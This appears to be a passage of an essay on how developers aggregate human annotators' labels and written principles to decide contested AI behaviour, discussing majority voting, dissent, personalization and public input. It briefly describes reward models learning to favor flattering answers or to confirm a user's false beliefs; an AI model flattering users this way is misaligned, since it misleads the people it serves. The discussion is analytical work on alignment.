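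Annotators have several reasons to make the same mistakes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes workers who give the answers they think the client wants because disagreement could cost them money. That is close to what the designers want if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, but it makes many annotators equivalent to one source when they are supposed to supply independent evidence. The review also describes a shift towards having people check labels suggested by a model. People tend to confirm plausible suggestions, so annotators end up sharing the model's errors.

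A developer who has correct answers for some items can measure the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this for language models that act as judges. The researchers simulated how accurate the majority would be if each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently, allowing for the difficulty of each item. They compared this with the majority's actual accuracy and estimated that the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The figure may not hold for people, but the same test would work on human labels.

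### Who can speak for users

Under the authority model, the majority doesn't have to be right, so its power needs another justification. Coyne thinks being hired by a developer doesn't give a lone annotator authority over other people. A group could have authority if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

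The usual panels fall well short of this. The InstructGPT contractors were hired partly because they agreed with the researchers, so they can't represent anyone else. The panel also has to include the people affected, who are not always users. In the phone example, 15-year-olds have the most to lose and are unlikely to be among the annotators. Even PRISM's representative British and American samples meet only half of Coyne's test, since a developer also has to agree to be bound by their judgments.

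One objection is that annotators answer to the developer and so can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies to supervise the government itself. The comparison is only convincing if the developer gives up the power to remove inconvenient votes. The HelpSteer2 team removed people who often disagreed with the others, which may be reasonable quality control, but a legislature couldn't work if members were removed for disagreeing.

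Majority rule also has less authority over people who always lose. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they vote on many issues and can expect to win on others. The steady dissenter described earlier loses every vote about mocking religion, which may be the subject she cares about most. Someone who loses just as often, but on scattered subjects, has the same deviation rate but a much weaker case for extra weight or a separate arrangement.

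### The case for keeping dissent

Xu and colleagues go further and call variation in human labels an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). In their view, disagreement expresses the plurality of human values, so developers should preserve it whether or not it makes a model more accurate. They want datasets to include diverse annotators, every individual label and several types of feedback.

They accept that some situations require a single decision, and suggest doing what courts do, which is to issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions. In the phone example, a developer could train the assistant to refuse while keeping the dissenter's label and her reason. If the policy later frustrated worried parents, the record would show that an annotator had predicted this. Storing the label and reason takes almost no space, although writing the reason takes the annotator's time.

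That argument relies only on the chance that the dissent will be useful later. The stronger claim, that variation has value in itself, is harder to defend. Xu and colleagues propose measuring how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of people's answers. They don't want to preserve errors, but if 30% of people wrongly believed that a dose was safe, a model would score best by repeating the mistake 30% of the time. The measure therefore only makes sense for questions without a correct answer.

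Munir and colleagues make a different case, that dissenters often know something the majority doesn't. They cite research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and research in which men's ratings of street safety missed risks that women face. If the question is whether a street is safe for women, a mostly male majority can be wrong. This supports giving these dissenters' labels more weight as evidence, whether or not disagreement is valuable in itself. Coyne likewise argues that when annotators judge harm, including a wide range of people matters more than getting the proportions exact.

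The review is a poor guide to how often majority voting does damage. It identifies themes instead of counting cases, and its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which favor critical papers. The reviewers themselves used a majority rule to screen titles and abstracts, passing a paper if two of three voted for it, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached consensus. That was sensible because they had shared criteria and had to settle on one list.

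### Facts, serious harm and personalization

Kraus and Kroll would preserve disagreement only on tasks that call for it. When annotators count how often a name appears in a document, a deviating count is an error. But deciding whether a sentence is sexist requires annotators to draw on their own experience, and Kraus and Kroll expect reasonable people to differ. They still don't consider every label on a subjective task equally valid, because people make mistakes on those tasks too.

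Serious harm also calls for a common standard, because the consequences fall on people who had no say. If 2% of annotators would give a user instructions for making a bomb, an assistant that reproduced this split would provide them 20,000 times in a million such requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. Most of them forbid contributing to catastrophic risks, physical harm or lawbreaking. Users can freely adjust tone, depth and format.

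Giving each user an assistant that follows their own preferences does not remove the need for a consensus. If someone keeps choosing answers that confirm a false belief about vaccines, a reward model trained on their choices learns to favor those answers. Adapting to someone's religion or politics also means inferring and storing sensitive information about them. And personalization serves the user, not other people the answer affects, so a parent's assistant would learn to give response A regardless of the child's interests.

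OpenAI's policy partly addresses this by making truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, so the assistant isn't supposed to drift towards a user's views without the user noticing. Users can still ask for a one-sided answer, but they know that it is one-sided.

### Choosing a response and endorsing a value

The annotator who chose A may believe that parents have a right to check on their children, or she may have a teenager and want to know how it's done, or just find B preachy. She could also want A for herself and still think the assistant should refuse everybody, because some people asking are lying about whose phone it is. Preferring one answer doesn't show that she endorses a value, which means being willing to stand by it in other cases, including inconvenient ones.

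The wording of the task affects which of these the label measures. Coyne contrasts asking annotators which output they prefer with asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. A developer who asks the first question and treats the labels as answers to the second has measured the wrong thing, even if every annotator is careful and consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes. A preference can show most of these signs without being a value the person endorses. For example, someone may reliably say that assistants shouldn't flatter people but just as reliably choose the more flattering of two responses, and a reward model trained on those choices learns to favor flattery.

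Comparisons show how people choose between particular responses under particular instructions. For tone and length, that is most of what a developer needs to know. To learn people's values, the developer also has to ask them for their reasons, or for a rule they would apply to everyone, and let them consider the rule's drawbacks.

### Written principles and public input

Developers increasingly use written principles instead of labels to specify contested behavior. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model uses a set of principles to make the comparisons between responses that annotators would otherwise make. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec. Outsiders can read written principles and object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with a reward model.

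OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how the company's models should behave. Participants each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response may be a matter of opinion, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

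The 80% figure measures agreement with the Spec, so it doesn't show how much people agreed with one another. Suppose it refers to pairs of responses. If 80% of people side with the Spec on every pair, two people picked at random will disagree 32% of the time, and no revision can satisfy everyone. If everyone sides with the Spec on the same 80% of pairs and opposes it on the rest, people never disagree with each other, and a revision can fix the Spec. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It also didn't check its final proposals with them.

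In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had reasons for keeping the final say, since participants judged each prompt in isolation and could favor allowing erotica without having considered children's safety, or favor political persuasion without considering its use on a mass scale. Those are reasons to overrule participants, but also to give them more information and time.

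*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written with contributions from several Claude models, is Anthropic's final authority on what it wants Claude to be. *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, along with a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says the document isn't a constitution that flows from the governed. The writers took advice, but training Claude on the text extends their own judgment to the model.

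Principles also differ depending on who writes them. Microsoft's code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, rejects the idea of AI welfare, while Anthropic's constitution calls the company "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they have stated a trade-off precisely, but this is agreement only among people who work there.

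People can also agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. For the locked phone, human agency could favor helping the parent and harm minimization could favor protecting the child, so three people who accept all five values could still split two to one.

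When a single language model applies the principles, it supplies only one reading, so that split never appears in the data. OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the rankings depend on which model does the ranking. A developer could measure the remaining disagreement by having several people and several models apply the same principle to the same responses and counting how often they depart from the majority reading. If they disagree about the phone case, the developer could add it to the written principles as an example, alongside the dissenting view.
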